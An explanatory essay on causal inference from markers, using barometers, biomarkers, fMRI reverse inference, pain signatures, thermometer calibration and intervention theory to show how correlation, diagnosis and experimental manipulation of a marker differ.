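# Inferring a hidden process from a marker, and from experiments that change the marker

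## Markers, hidden processes and interventions

A barometer measures atmospheric pressure, which comes from the weight of the air above. In the common household type, a sealed metal chamber shrinks or swells as the air pressure changes, and a lever transfers that movement to a needle on a dial. Makers often print words such as "stormy" and "fair" around the dial because, according to National Geographic, a rapid drop in pressure means a low-pressure system is arriving, and low pressure usually brings cloud, rain or wind. People can therefore use the needle to predict storms, but pushing it to "stormy" by hand does not change the weather.

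Many measurements in research resemble a barometer's needle. A doctor who cannot see inflammation inside an artery measures a blood protein that rises with it, and an engineer who wants to know what information a language model has encoded looks for a pattern in the numbers it computes. Researchers then have to work out what the measurement shows about the hidden process, and what they can learn by forcing the measured quantity up or down. Both are easy with a barometer because people know how barometers work, but researchers usually don't know how their measurement is connected to the hidden process.

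### Terms

A marker is a measurable substance or signal that accompanies a process and that people use as evidence of it. The hidden process is the process or state of interest, which nobody can observe directly. For the barometer, the marker is the needle's position and the hidden process is the air pressure.

In medicine, a marker is called a biomarker. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, defines it as a characteristic measured "as an indicator of normal biological processes, pathogenic processes, or biological responses". This definition does not require the biomarker to affect the process. The glossary also separates biomarkers from measures of how a person feels, functions or survives, so a better biomarker reading does not by definition mean that the patient is better off.

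A readout is another observable, besides the marker, that someone uses to judge whether the hidden process changed. Storms can serve as a readout for air pressure, and so can a second barometer on a neighbour's wall.

An intervention is a change imposed on a variable from outside, which replaces the variable's usual causes. While a finger holds a barometer's needle, the metal chamber no longer determines where the needle points. The core requirement is that an intervention on one variable can affect a second variable only through the first. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, considers an experimenter who fails this requirement by changing the atmospheric pressure in order to change the reading. The pressure change would also affect the storms, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that readings cause storms. Woodward also counts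 a natural event as an intervention if it has the right causal features.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a drawing of which variables influence which. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The graph for the barometer is

reading ← pressure → storm

Omitting an arrow between the reading and the storm is also a claim, and often more open to dispute than drawing one. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, consider such graphs valuable mainly because investigators must state openly which variables they believe do not cause others, so other researchers can disagree.

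According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow runs from X to Y if there is some way of holding all the other variables in the graph fixed so that an intervention on X still changes Y. Whether there is an arrow between two variables therefore depends on which others the graph includes. A graph of a barometer may have a single arrow from pressure to reading. If the graph of the same barometer also includes the metal chamber, two arrows replace that one, pressure → chamber → reading, because pressure moves the needle only through the chamber.

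Changes travel only in the direction of the arrows. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill, in which the knob sets the gas level, the gas feeds the flame and the flame cooks the meat. Imposing a low flame by other means, such as kerosene and a match, changes how the meat turns out but not the gas level.

The usual graphs also contain no loops, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. But real processes have feedback. For example, gum disease may worsen a patient's immune response, which then worsens the gum disease. One way to draw feedback without a loop is to give each variable a separate point for each moment, with arrows running from earlier to later.

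### Observing a value and setting it

A forecaster who sees a low barometer reading can infer something about the pressure, and from that something about the chance of a storm, but pushing the needle down provides no information about either. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. If M is the marker, here the barometer reading, then Pr(storm | M = low) is the probability of a storm given that someone has observed a low reading, and Pr(storm | do(M = low)) is the probability given that someone has set the reading to low.

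An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Out of 1,000 days, 200 have low pressure. The barometer reads low on 90% of the low-pressure days and on 5% of the others. Storms come on 60% of the low-pressure days and on 5% of the others. If nobody interferes with the barometer, it reads low on 220 days, and 180 of those have low pressure.

| Reading | Days | Days with low pressure | Days with a storm |
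|---|---|---|---|
| Observed low | 220 | 180 (82%) | 110 (50%) |
| Observed high | 780 | 20 (3%) | 50 (6%) |
| Set to low, do(M = low) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 160 (16%) |
| Set to high, do(M = high) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 160 (16%) |

A storm is about eight times as likely after an observed low barometer reading as after an observed high one, but setting the reading does not change the chance of a storm.

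The arithmetic behind the table is short. Write P for the pressure and R for the readout, here the storm. Because pressure is the only cause of the other two variables in the graph, the probability of any combination is a product of three terms:

Pr(P, M, R) = Pr(P) × Pr(M | P) × Pr(R | P)

An intervention that sets M to low deletes the middle term, which describes how the reading normally depends on pressure, and puts 1 in its place. The other two terms stay as they were. Summing over low and normal pressure gives

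Pr(storm | do(M = low)) = 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.16

For an observed low reading the calculation has the same form with different weights:

Pr(storm | M = low) = 0.82 × 0.60 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.50

The weather behaves the same way in both lines, but the share of low-pressure days differs. It is 82% among days when the barometer reads low on its own and 20% among days when someone holds it at low with a finger.

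An observer who never moved the needle could not work out from these three variables alone that it has no influence. Suppose the needle did control the air, so that the graph was reading → pressure → storm. If the needle pointed low on 22% of days, low pressure followed on 82% of those days and on 3% of the rest, and storms depended on pressure as before, the records would match the two "observed" rows exactly. But pushing the needle to low would then raise the chance of a storm to 50%. Woodward makes the general point that two causal structures can imply all the same correlations but different results for some intervention. People reject the needle-controls-air graph because they know how a barometer is built, and that knowledge comes from outside the records.

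Which of the two probabilities to use depends on the purpose. Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, illustrates this with red wine and heart attacks. Suppose moderate wine drinkers have fewer heart attacks only because some social or economic factor leads people both to drink moderately and to live healthily in other ways. An insurer setting premiums can still use the observed rate among drinkers, since it does not plan to change what anyone drinks. A health official who wants to pay people to drink wine needs the rate under do(wine), because the observed rate would be misleading.

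The simplest way to find a do-probability is to set the variable with a random device. If a coin toss decides each morning whether the needle goes to low or high, the needle's position is independent of that day's pressure. Letting the experimenter choose the position is not enough, because the choice may depend on the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks at the atmospheric pressure and then sets the needle to match. Readings and storms remain correlated in that experiment, although the readings do not cause the storms.

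### Arrangements that make a marker and a process correlate

Two variables correlate when knowing the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, states that if two variables correlate, then one causes the other, perhaps through intermediate steps, or they share a common cause. Most causal inference depends on this rule. Papineau also describes exceptions, one of which, sample selection, is common in medical data. A marker can also be part of the process it indicates, rather than a cause or effect of it. There are therefore five possible arrangements of a marker M and a hidden process P.

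- P causes M (P → M). Smoking stains a smoker's fingertips yellow, so a dentist can suspect the habit without ever seeing a cigarette.
- M causes P (M → P). The height of the flame under a closed grill indicates how far the meat has cooked, because the flame does the cooking.
- A common cause influences both (M ← C → P). People who own more bookshelves have less gum disease, in an example from Bashir and colleagues, because higher income and education bring both books and dental care.
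- M is a component of P. The contraction of the heart's ventricles indicates that the heart is pumping, and the contraction is part of the pumping.
- Selection of the sample (M → S ← P, where S stands for being in the sample). Two unrelated illnesses can appear linked in a clinic's records if either illness brings people to the clinic.

A by-product is a marker that the process causes but that does not affect the process. The yellow stain on a smoker's fingers is one, and so is a barometer reading. Scrubbing the fingers removes the stain but does not change the smoking. A by-product can be an excellent marker, because its value as evidence depends on how closely it follows the process.

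A common cause is a factor that influences two variables and so makes them correlate. A marker that shares a common cause with a process is easy to confuse with a by-product of that process, because in both cases changing the marker does not affect the process. However, a by-product normally changes when its process does. If bookshelves and gum disease correlate only through a common cause, a treatment that acts directly on the disease will not change the number of bookshelves in the patient's house.

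A component is part of the process rather than a cause or an effect of it. For example, the contraction of the ventricles is part of the heart's pumping, while the pulse at the wrist is an effect of it. Changing a process always changes at least one of its parts, so tests for components need their own design.

Selection is the least intuitive of the five. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an invented hospital where gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated. Medical students want to know whether the two diseases go together. Half of them use the records of 10,000 randomly chosen patients and find a risk ratio of 1.0, meaning arthritis is equally common in people with and without gout. To save time, the others use only the 1,427 of those patients who attended the rheumatology clinic. They find a risk ratio of 0.11, as if gout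 protected people from arthritis. The ratio is low because both diseases send people to the clinic, so a clinic patient without gout is there for some other reason, often arthritis. Statistical adjustment afterwards cannot repair a sample chosen this way. A marker and a process can become correlated for the same reason, for instance when a laboratory receives blood only from people who saw a doctor because they had either a high marker or an obvious illness.

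Papineau's other exceptions include shared trends. The water level in Venice and the price of bread in London have both risen since 1800, so each predicts the other even though they have nothing to do with each other.

These arrangements can also combine, as when a process P raises a marker M that then affects P, while a common cause affects both. It is still useful to distinguish the arrangements because they can produce the same correlation, while setting M has different effects depending on the arrangement. If M causes P, setting M changes P. If M is a component of P, setting M changes that component, and the rest of P may or may not change. If M is a by-product of P, or is connected to P only by a common cause or the selection of the sample, setting M does not change P.

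### Why an experiment on the marker needs a readout

A researcher who sets M to test whether it affects P still cannot observe P, and has to infer any change in P from some readout R. The experiment therefore tests the arrow from M to P only under an assumption about how P and R are connected.

In the barometer example, suppose an experimenter sets the needle by coin toss and finds that storms come on 16% of days whichever way it points. The experimenter can soundly conclude that the needle does not affect the pressure, because storms are much more common on low-pressure days (60%) than on other days (5%). If the needle governed the pressure, the storm rates at the two settings would differ greatly. But if storms came on 16% of days regardless of pressure, the experimenter would see the same rate at both settings whether or not the needle affected the pressure. The storm count would then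 carry no information about the pressure, and the needle experiment would not reveal this. A readout can also wrongly suggest an effect. A recording pen fixed to the needle, for example, would move whenever the needle did, even if the pressure stayed the same.

The experimenter could use a second barometer instead of storms as the readout, but would then need evidence that the second barometer is accurate. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, notes that its National Weather Service offices were still checking their metal-chamber barometers against mercury barometers in the 1990s, and that electronic pressure sensors also need calibration against mercury. The physics of the mercury barometer is well understood. Air pressing on a pool of mercury holds up a column of it in a glass tube, and the height of the column follows from the pressure. No instrument for measuring inflammation in an artery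 wall, or a belief in a neural network, is as well supported. An experimenter who changes a marker of such a process has to defend two links, the one between the marker and the process and the one between the process and the readout, without being able to observe the process itself.

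## What a correlation between marker and process supports

People can use a marker that correlates with a hidden process as a diagnostic sign, as doctors use a blood test for a disease. The strength of the evidence depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the probability that the marker is positive when the process is present, and specificity is the probability that it is negative when the process is absent. The base rate is the probability of the process before anyone looks at the marker. In the invented barometer example, the needle had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for low pressure, and the base rate of low pressure was 20%.

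### Bayes' rule and base rates

If a marker has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of 1,000 people have the process, the marker is positive in 90 of those 100 and in 10% of the other 900, another 90 people. Only half of the people with a positive marker therefore have the process. If only 10 of the 1,000 people have the process, the marker is positive in 9 of them and in 99 of the other 990, so 9 of the 108 people with a positive marker, or about 8%, have the process.

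Bayes' rule puts this calculation in general form. With P for "the process is present" and M for "the marker is positive", it reads

Pr(P | M) = Pr(M | P) × Pr(P) / [Pr(M | P) × Pr(P) + Pr(M | not P) × Pr(not P)]

Pr(M | P) is the sensitivity, and Pr(M | not P) is one minus the specificity. Pr(P) is the base rate, or prior probability. The result is the posterior probability.

The rule is easier to apply with odds. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which for a positive marker is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity. Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Prior odds of 1 to 9 (a base rate of 10%) become even odds, and prior odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11.

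| Base rate | Chance of the process if the marker is positive | Chance of the process if the marker is negative | Correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.62 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.26 |

The marker responds to the process the same way in every row, but the correlation between them falls from 0.80 to 0.26 as the process becomes rarer. The correlation coefficient alone is therefore not enough to work out what a positive result means for a particular person. The rare-process row shows that a marker can be nearly useless for confirming a process but still good for ruling it out.

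### Reading a mental process from a brain scan

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Researchers often infer from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process was occurring, which is called reverse inference. The primer *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025) gives an example of how this inference can fail. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention, so an active amygdala does not show that someone is afraid.

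In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of reasoning from activity in a brain region to a cognitive process. This reasoning is deductively invalid, because "if the process occurs, the region is active" does not imply the reverse. Poldrack argued that the activity can still be evidence for the process, and that Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. The strength depends mainly on selectivity, meaning how much more often the region is active with the process than without it.

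Poldrack tested this on Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. The BrainMap database held 3,222 experimental comparisons, which its curators had labelled by type of task. Poldrack counted how many reported activity inside a cube 20 mm wide, centred on a point in that area.

| | Language task | Other task |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
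| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%), a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If language processing had an even chance of being involved beforehand, seeing activity raises that chance to 69%. By a convention that Poldrack cites, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and a ratio above 10 is strong. Finding no activity is even weaker evidence, lowering an even chance only to about 47%.

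Smaller regions were more selective. The ratio was 4.5 for a 4 mm cube around the same point and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube. Researchers who talk about "Broca's area" often mean a region as large as a 28 mm cube, so many of their inferences probably rely on a region with low selectivity.

Defenders of reverse inference mostly accept this arithmetic but dispute how often selectivity is that low. The psychologist Florian Hutzler proposed calculating selectivity within a single task, where fewer processes could explain the activity. In his reply, *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013), Poldrack agreed with the analysis but noted that researchers rarely have data from a similar task and usually turn to reverse inference when they don't know what to expect. He also objected to the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which reviewers had begun using to criticize papers.

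Another defence is that researchers often need only to choose between two explanations. Del Pinal and Nathan (2013) illustrate this in *There and Up Again* with moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley. Most people would flip a switch to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save five. They might be applying a rule against using a person as a means, or a negative emotion might be overriding their comparison of how many people would die. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people considering such cases and found that the pushing dilemmas produced more activity in regions associated with emotion. Del Pinal and Nathan argue that this result and other evidence, such as the finding that people in a good mood are more willing to push, favour the emotional explanation.

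This kind of comparison requires only that the region be more active under one explanation than under the other, not that it be exclusive to emotion. Even that condition is hard to meet here because, as Del Pinal and Nathan acknowledge, people who follow a rule may also feel bad about pushing someone. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) rejects the inference altogether, on the ground that the regions in question take part in too many different processes.

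The most convincing defence comes from building a marker and measuring its selectivity. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, applied heat to the forearms of 20 volunteers and used machine learning to find a pattern of activity across many brain regions that predicted how much pain they reported. Each new scan gets a score for how strongly it shows the pattern, and a score above a threshold counts as pain. Van Oudenhove, Kragel and colleagues (2020), in *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation*, tested the pattern on 270 people from 18 studies, six of which caused pain while the rest involved negative emotion or demanding mental tasks. Sensitivity was 73% and specificity 92%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 9, four times the figure for Broca's area. That ratio may be slightly too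 high, because the threshold was the one that worked best on those same scans.

But specificity depends on the alternatives. In one experiment, Wager and colleagues scanned people who had recently gone through a painful break-up as they looked at a photograph of their former partner. The signature wrongly indicated physical pain in 27% of these cases, and the likelihood ratio for physical pain against rejection was only about 3.

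Base rates also complicate the inference from marker to process. Calzavarini and Cevolani describe an example in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*. In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger concluded that activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex indicates pain rather than conflict, effortful control or the detection of important events. They relied on Neurosynth, a database of terms and brain coordinates extracted automatically from thousands of papers. Its creator, Tal Yarkoni, objected that they had compared pain with only three other groups of terms and had ranked the candidates by statistical significance instead of posterior probability.

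Neurosynth also gives every term a prior of 50% by default, although pain features in about 3.5% of the studies and memory in 16%. If activity in a region had a likelihood ratio of 5 for pain, it would imply an 83% chance of pain with the default prior and 15% with a prior of 3.5%. Neither prior is right for a person in a scanner, because the share of studies about pain does not measure how often people are in pain.

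### A by-product can be an excellent sign

None of these calculations depends on whether the marker causes the process or the process causes the marker, so a by-product can score well on all of them. The barometer's needle, for example, has a likelihood ratio of 18 for low pressure. Doctors diagnose diabetes from haemoglobin A1c, the share of a blood protein that has sugar attached to it. They can do this because the share rises when blood glucose has been high for weeks, even though it doesn't keep the glucose high.

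Something can also influence a process without being a good sign of it. Smoking is the main cause of lung cancer, but most smokers do not have the disease, so smoking alone is weak evidence that a patient has it.

In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes two kinds of inference from brain scans. A predictive reverse inference claims only that activity in a region makes a mental process likely. A functional one also claims that the region's activity carries out the process. Suppose activity in region A carries out the process and also triggers activity in region B. Activity in B may then predict the process as well as activity in A does, although B has no part in carrying it out. Weiskopf calls signals that support only the prediction "cognitive biomarkers", and suggests that a brain signature of lying could be useful in court without showing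 how the brain produces a lie.

Nathan and Del Pinal argued in *The Future of Cognitive Neuroscience?* (2017) that classifiers trained on activity patterns answer the complaint about selectivity. Weiskopf replies that they answer it only for prediction. Such a classifier weights each small volume of the brain by how much it helps to distinguish two conditions, and it can use any difference between them. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, mentions a study that could decode the processing of rewards and punishments from 30% of the volumes scanned, spread over almost every major division of the brain. It's hard to believe that all that tissue has the function of processing rewards. The same caution applies to probes, which are used as diagnostic signs of what a language model has encoded (see "Reading internal signals in neural networks").

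### When the setting changes

A barometer calibrated at the coast will read low every day in a town at 1,500 metres, because air pressure falls with altitude. It still responds correctly to pressure, but a low reading no longer predicts a storm. Markers can fail in the same way when researchers use them with a different group of people or in a different laboratory.

A change in the base rate is the simplest reason, and Bayes' rule can correct for it. Changes in sensitivity or specificity are harder to correct. They can occur because the new group has more of the other conditions that raise the marker, or milder forms of the process, or because the marker is measured with a different instrument. If the correlation came from a common cause or from the way people entered the sample, it may vanish, as the link between gout and arthritis did outside the rheumatology clinic.

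The pain signature is a documented case. Wager and colleagues chose a threshold that separated painful from warm stimulation with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity in their original 20 volunteers. When they applied the same threshold to the 40 people with recent break-ups, sensitivity fell to 85% and specificity to 78%. If pain and no pain are equally likely beforehand, the probability of pain after a positive result therefore fell from 95% to 79%. Some decline is normal when a threshold is applied to new data, and the second experiment also averaged fewer scans per person. For another group, tested in a scanner with twice the magnetic field strength, the researchers had to estimate a new threshold.

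The signature was more reliable for comparisons within one person. When used to pick which of two scans from the same participant involved more pain, it was right every time in the original group and 93% of the time in the break-up group. This comparison doesn't need a threshold that works for everyone, so differences between people and between scanners matter less.

Sometimes nobody has measured how well a marker performs in the group where it will matter. *Judging Quality and Coordination in Biomarker Diagnostic Development* (Hey, 2015) describes one such case, involving cetuximab, a drug for colorectal cancer that blocks a growth-signal receptor called EGFR. US regulators approved the drug for patients whose tumours had a lot of EGFR, because it seemed obvious that those tumours would respond best. But the trials behind the approval had excluded patients with low EGFR, so they could not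 show whether the marker separated responders from non-responders. Patients with low EGFR later turned out to respond too. The useful marker was a mutation in a different gene, KRAS, which identified patients whom the drug was unlikely to help. In the meantime, some patients had missed an effective treatment, and others had taken a toxic drug without benefit.

### Calibrating without a standard

Filling in a table of sensitivity and specificity requires knowing in which cases the process was present. For cetuximab, doctors could eventually see whether tumours shrank. When nobody can observe the process, the table's columns depend on another marker. Poldrack's "language" column, for example, was based on the tasks people were doing, not on observing language processing in their heads. The abstract of a talk by the philosopher Roskies, in UC Irvine School of Social Sciences' *Inference in Neuroimaging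 and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025), accordingly calls the step from mental process to brain activity more problematic than neuroscientists have recognised, and the criticism of reverse inference overdone.

The pain signature has the same problem. Wager and colleagues wanted a measure for people who cannot describe their pain, such as infants and barely conscious patients, but they trained it on healthy adults' reports. If a report and the signature conflict, it isn't clear which one to believe.

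Early makers of thermometers faced this problem, as the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To measure temperature by the height of a mercury column, they had to know how mercury expands as it gets hotter. Finding that out by experiment seemed to require known temperatures, and therefore a thermometer that already worked.

According to Chang, people escaped the circle by correcting one imperfect standard with another. They began with touch. Early instruments had no numerical scale and showed only whether something was hotter or colder. People trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch, and then used them to correct touch when the two disagreed. If you put one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, and then both in the same bowl of lukewarm water, the bowl feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. An instrument moved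 from side to side in the bowl shows no difference, so it is more sensible to doubt the hands.

A numerical temperature scale needed fixed points. Thermometers returned to nearly the same mark whenever someone put them in boiling water, which suggested that water always boils at one temperature. Investigators used boiling water to improve their thermometers, and the better thermometers then showed that the boiling point varies slightly with air pressure and even with the vessel. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended placing the thermometer in the steam, whose temperature was steadier than the water's.

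Marking the scale between the fixed points was harder. Makers marked 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling and divided the distance evenly, which is accurate only if the liquid expands evenly. Liquids expand differently, so when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer made this way reads about 44 and a water thermometer about 26.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that a place has only one temperature at a given moment, so thermometers of a good type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed closely. He therefore preferred air thermometers. Later in the century, physicists used the theory of heat engines to define temperature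 without reference to any particular substance, and air thermometers were found to follow that definition closely.

The escape worked because four conditions held. Touch was roughly right to begin with; otherwise there would have been no reason to trust the first instruments. Temperature is a single quantity, so if two thermometers in the same place disagreed, at least one was wrong. The instruments also had different faults, which comparison could expose. If all air thermometers had shared one distortion, they would have agreed with each other, and Regnault's test would not have detected it. Finally, two thermometers can be brought to the same temperature by putting them in the same bath. Researchers have no equivalent for pain, because applying the same heat to two people's arms does not ensure that they feel the same pain.

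### Construct validity

Psychologists can't calibrate a test the way a thermometer is calibrated in a bath, and they often have no agreed standard for the trait they want to measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to proceed without such a standard, using the history of the thermometer as an example. They called a postulated attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, a construct. A theory connects the construct to other constructs and to observable things, and they called this web of connections a nomological network. A test of anxiety has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. For instance, scores might rise before an examination or differ between patients and healthy people.

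If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be mistaken, or the experiment may have been a poor check of the prediction. It can be hard to tell which. For example, we would expect a brain measure of pain to predict how much a person grimaces. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) tested existing pain signatures on volunteers exposed to painful heat and found that the signatures could not predict facial expression. The signatures may capture only part of pain, or they may measure pain well while grimacing has more to do with communicating it to others. The paper leans towards the view that each signature tracks a particular manifestation of pain, but the failed prediction alone fits either explanation.

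Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden objected to the whole approach in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), arguing that psychologists had confused validity with the evidence for it. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Correlations with other variables can be evidence that a test is valid, but they do not make it valid.

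By this definition, a marker measures a process only if the process affects it. A barometer measures air pressure, but bookshelves only predict gum disease, since the disease has no effect on them. The flame under a grill doesn't measure how far the meat has cooked either, because the flame causes the cooking. Components of a process fit the definition awkwardly, because they are parts of the process rather than effects of it. The distinction between measuring and predicting doesn't matter for diagnosis, but it matters when asking whether a treatment that changes the process will also change the marker.

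Borsboom's condition is also hard to verify from correlations alone, because statistical models that infer one unmeasured cause from several indicators assume that the process causes the marker (see "When several markers agree"). More direct evidence comes from changing the process and observing the marker. Wager and colleagues gave 21 people remifentanil, a powerful opioid painkiller, while applying painful heat. In one series of trials the participants knew about the drug, and in another the researchers told them they were receiving none. The drug substantially weakened the response of the pain signature, as it should if pain causes that response. But remifentanil acts on receptors in many parts of the brain, so it may also have weakened the response in ways that did not depend on reducing pain.

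## What it takes to change only the marker

In the barometer calculation, setting the reading to low meant replacing one term in a product with 1. Real experimenters have to change the marker physically, with a finger, a drug or a scalpel, and they may disturb other things as well. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, point out that a causal model's predictions apply to the world only once someone decides which real actions correspond to which interventions in the model. Presumably, an action counts as an intervention on a variable if it changes that variable in the intended way and changes nothing else in the system, such as how the outcome depends on the variable.

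### The marker, the process and the measurement

Suppose a child has a bacterial infection and a fever. The infection is the hidden process, and the marker is the child's body temperature, which a parent measures with a thermometer. The parent could get a lower reading by putting the child in a cool bath, by giving an antibiotic, or by holding the thermometer under a cold tap.

| Action | Infection | Body temperature | Thermometer reading |
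|---|---|---|---|
| Cool bath | Changes only if temperature affects it | Falls | Falls |
| Antibiotic | Weakens | Falls | Falls |
| Thermometer under cold tap | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |

Of these three ways of "bringing the temperature down", only the bath can test whether temperature affects the infection. The antibiotic lowers the temperature by acting on the infection, so the child's recovery is not evidence that lowering the temperature helped. The fall in temperature does suggest that temperature depends on the infection. The cold tap changes only the thermometer's reading.

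The same distinction applies to a blood protein that rises with inflammation. A researcher could remove the protein from the blood, treat the inflammation, or add something to the blood sample that interferes with the laboratory test. A causal graph with a single point for "protein level" would show the same change in each case. Distinguishing the three interventions requires separate points for the inflammation, the protein and the test result.

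### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward set out the conditions an action must meet to count as an intervention on one variable with respect to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four. Here M is the marker, and Y is the second variable, which may be the hidden process or a readout. In the examples, doctors want to know whether lowering a fever helps patients recover.

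1. **The action is the only cause of M.** A cool bath lowers a patient's temperature, but the infection still pushes it up, so the sickest patients may remain the hottest. If the hotter patients then recover more slowly, the reason may be the infection rather than the heat.
2. **The action does not affect Y by a route that bypasses M.** Patients may recover faster because the attention they get during the bath reassures them. The encyclopedia's example is a drug that has no effect of its own, but whose administration helps patients through a placebo effect.
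3. **Nothing that affects Y by another route causes the action.** If doctors bathe only the patients who look most ill, bathed patients will recover more slowly even if the baths are harmless. The experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the barometer's needle makes the same mistake.
4. **The other causes of Y do not change along with the action.** If a hospital happens to switch to a better antibiotic in the week it introduces the baths, patients may recover faster because of the antibiotic.

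In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong combines the last two conditions into a single requirement that the action be statistically independent of the other causes of Y. Doctors can meet this requirement, apart from chance differences between the groups, by tossing a coin to decide who gets a bath. But the coin toss does not ensure that the bath fully controls the temperature, or that it affects recovery only through the temperature. For the same reason, a randomised trial of a drug can establish the drug's effects without establishing the effect of a marker that the drug changes.

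None of the four conditions mentions whether M affects Y, so researchers can check them before they know whether it does. But they need other causal knowledge, such as whether baths help patients other than through M. Pearl's definition of an intervention requires every mechanism to stay intact except the one that normally sets M. The encyclopedia notes that the intact mechanisms seem to include any by which M affects Y, which makes the definition circular if it is meant to explain what it means for M to cause Y.

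### Fat-handed interventions

A fat-handed intervention changes the intended variable and also changes others by separate routes. Paracetamol, for example, lowers a fever and also relieves pain. If feverish patients feel better after taking it, the lower temperature may not have contributed to the improvement.

Whether this matters depends on Y. Paracetamol is a poor tool for testing whether a lower temperature makes patients feel better, but it might work well for testing whether it affects the number of bacteria in their blood, provided that pain relief does not affect the bacteria. Adding too large a vector to the numbers a language model computes can also be fat-handed (see "Changing internal signals in neural networks"). Philosophers disagree about whether changing a whole process is automatically fat-handed because its parts change too (see "Blocking and imitating a marker in memory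 research").

Dong discusses a medical controversy about fat-handedness. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman considered two trials that reduce obesity to the same level, one through exercise and the other through diet. They expected fewer deaths in the exercise trial because exercise has benefits of its own. They concluded that "the effect of obesity on mortality" is too vague to inform policy, and that researchers might do better to study diet and exercise directly.

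Dong replies that the trials could disagree for two reasons. Obesity itself might have no consistent effect on mortality, which would be good grounds to stop treating it as a cause. Or its effect might be consistent, and the side effects of diet and exercise might explain the whole difference. In that case researchers may be able to remove the side effects from the calculation.

In an invented example, the exercise programme prevents 7 deaths per 1,000 people and the diet prevents 5. Another study finds that, among people who do not lose weight, exercise prevents 3 deaths per 1,000 and the diet prevents 1. If the benefits add up, subtracting these leaves 4 deaths per 1,000 prevented by the weight loss in both trials, so the disagreement disappears. If subtraction left 4 in one trial and 1 in the other, the problem might lie with obesity as a variable.

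A related reply on Judea Pearl's blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, is that the argument confuses supposing that someone had a different body mass index with a particular method of changing it. If that is right, the question is meaningful, but researchers still need a way to answer it. Dong acknowledges that the data for removing the side effects may not exist. For a new drug that changes a marker, those data are usually missing, because nobody has a version of the drug with all the same side effects that leaves the marker unchanged.

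### Ambiguous manipulation

A manipulation is ambiguous when it sets a variable to a value that different underlying changes could produce, and those changes have different effects. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain the problem with an invented history of cholesterol research. In it, researchers find that people with high total cholesterol get more heart disease, and recommend diets that lower it. They do not know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, with HDL, which prevents it. Different diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with them give conflicting results.

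Suppose that, in invented units, total cholesterol is LDL + HDL and

harm = 2 × LDL − HDL

Someone could then raise the total by 10 in many ways:

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| +5 | +5 | +10 | +5 |
| 0 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| −10 | +20 | +10 | −40 |

The effect on harm of raising the total by 10 therefore depends on how it is raised. Observational data would still give a single number. If LDL and HDL vary independently and by the same amount across the population, people whose total is 10 units higher have on average 5 more units of harm. That figure correctly predicts harm in people whose cholesterol nobody has altered, but a drug that raised the total by 10 through HDL alone would reduce harm by 10.

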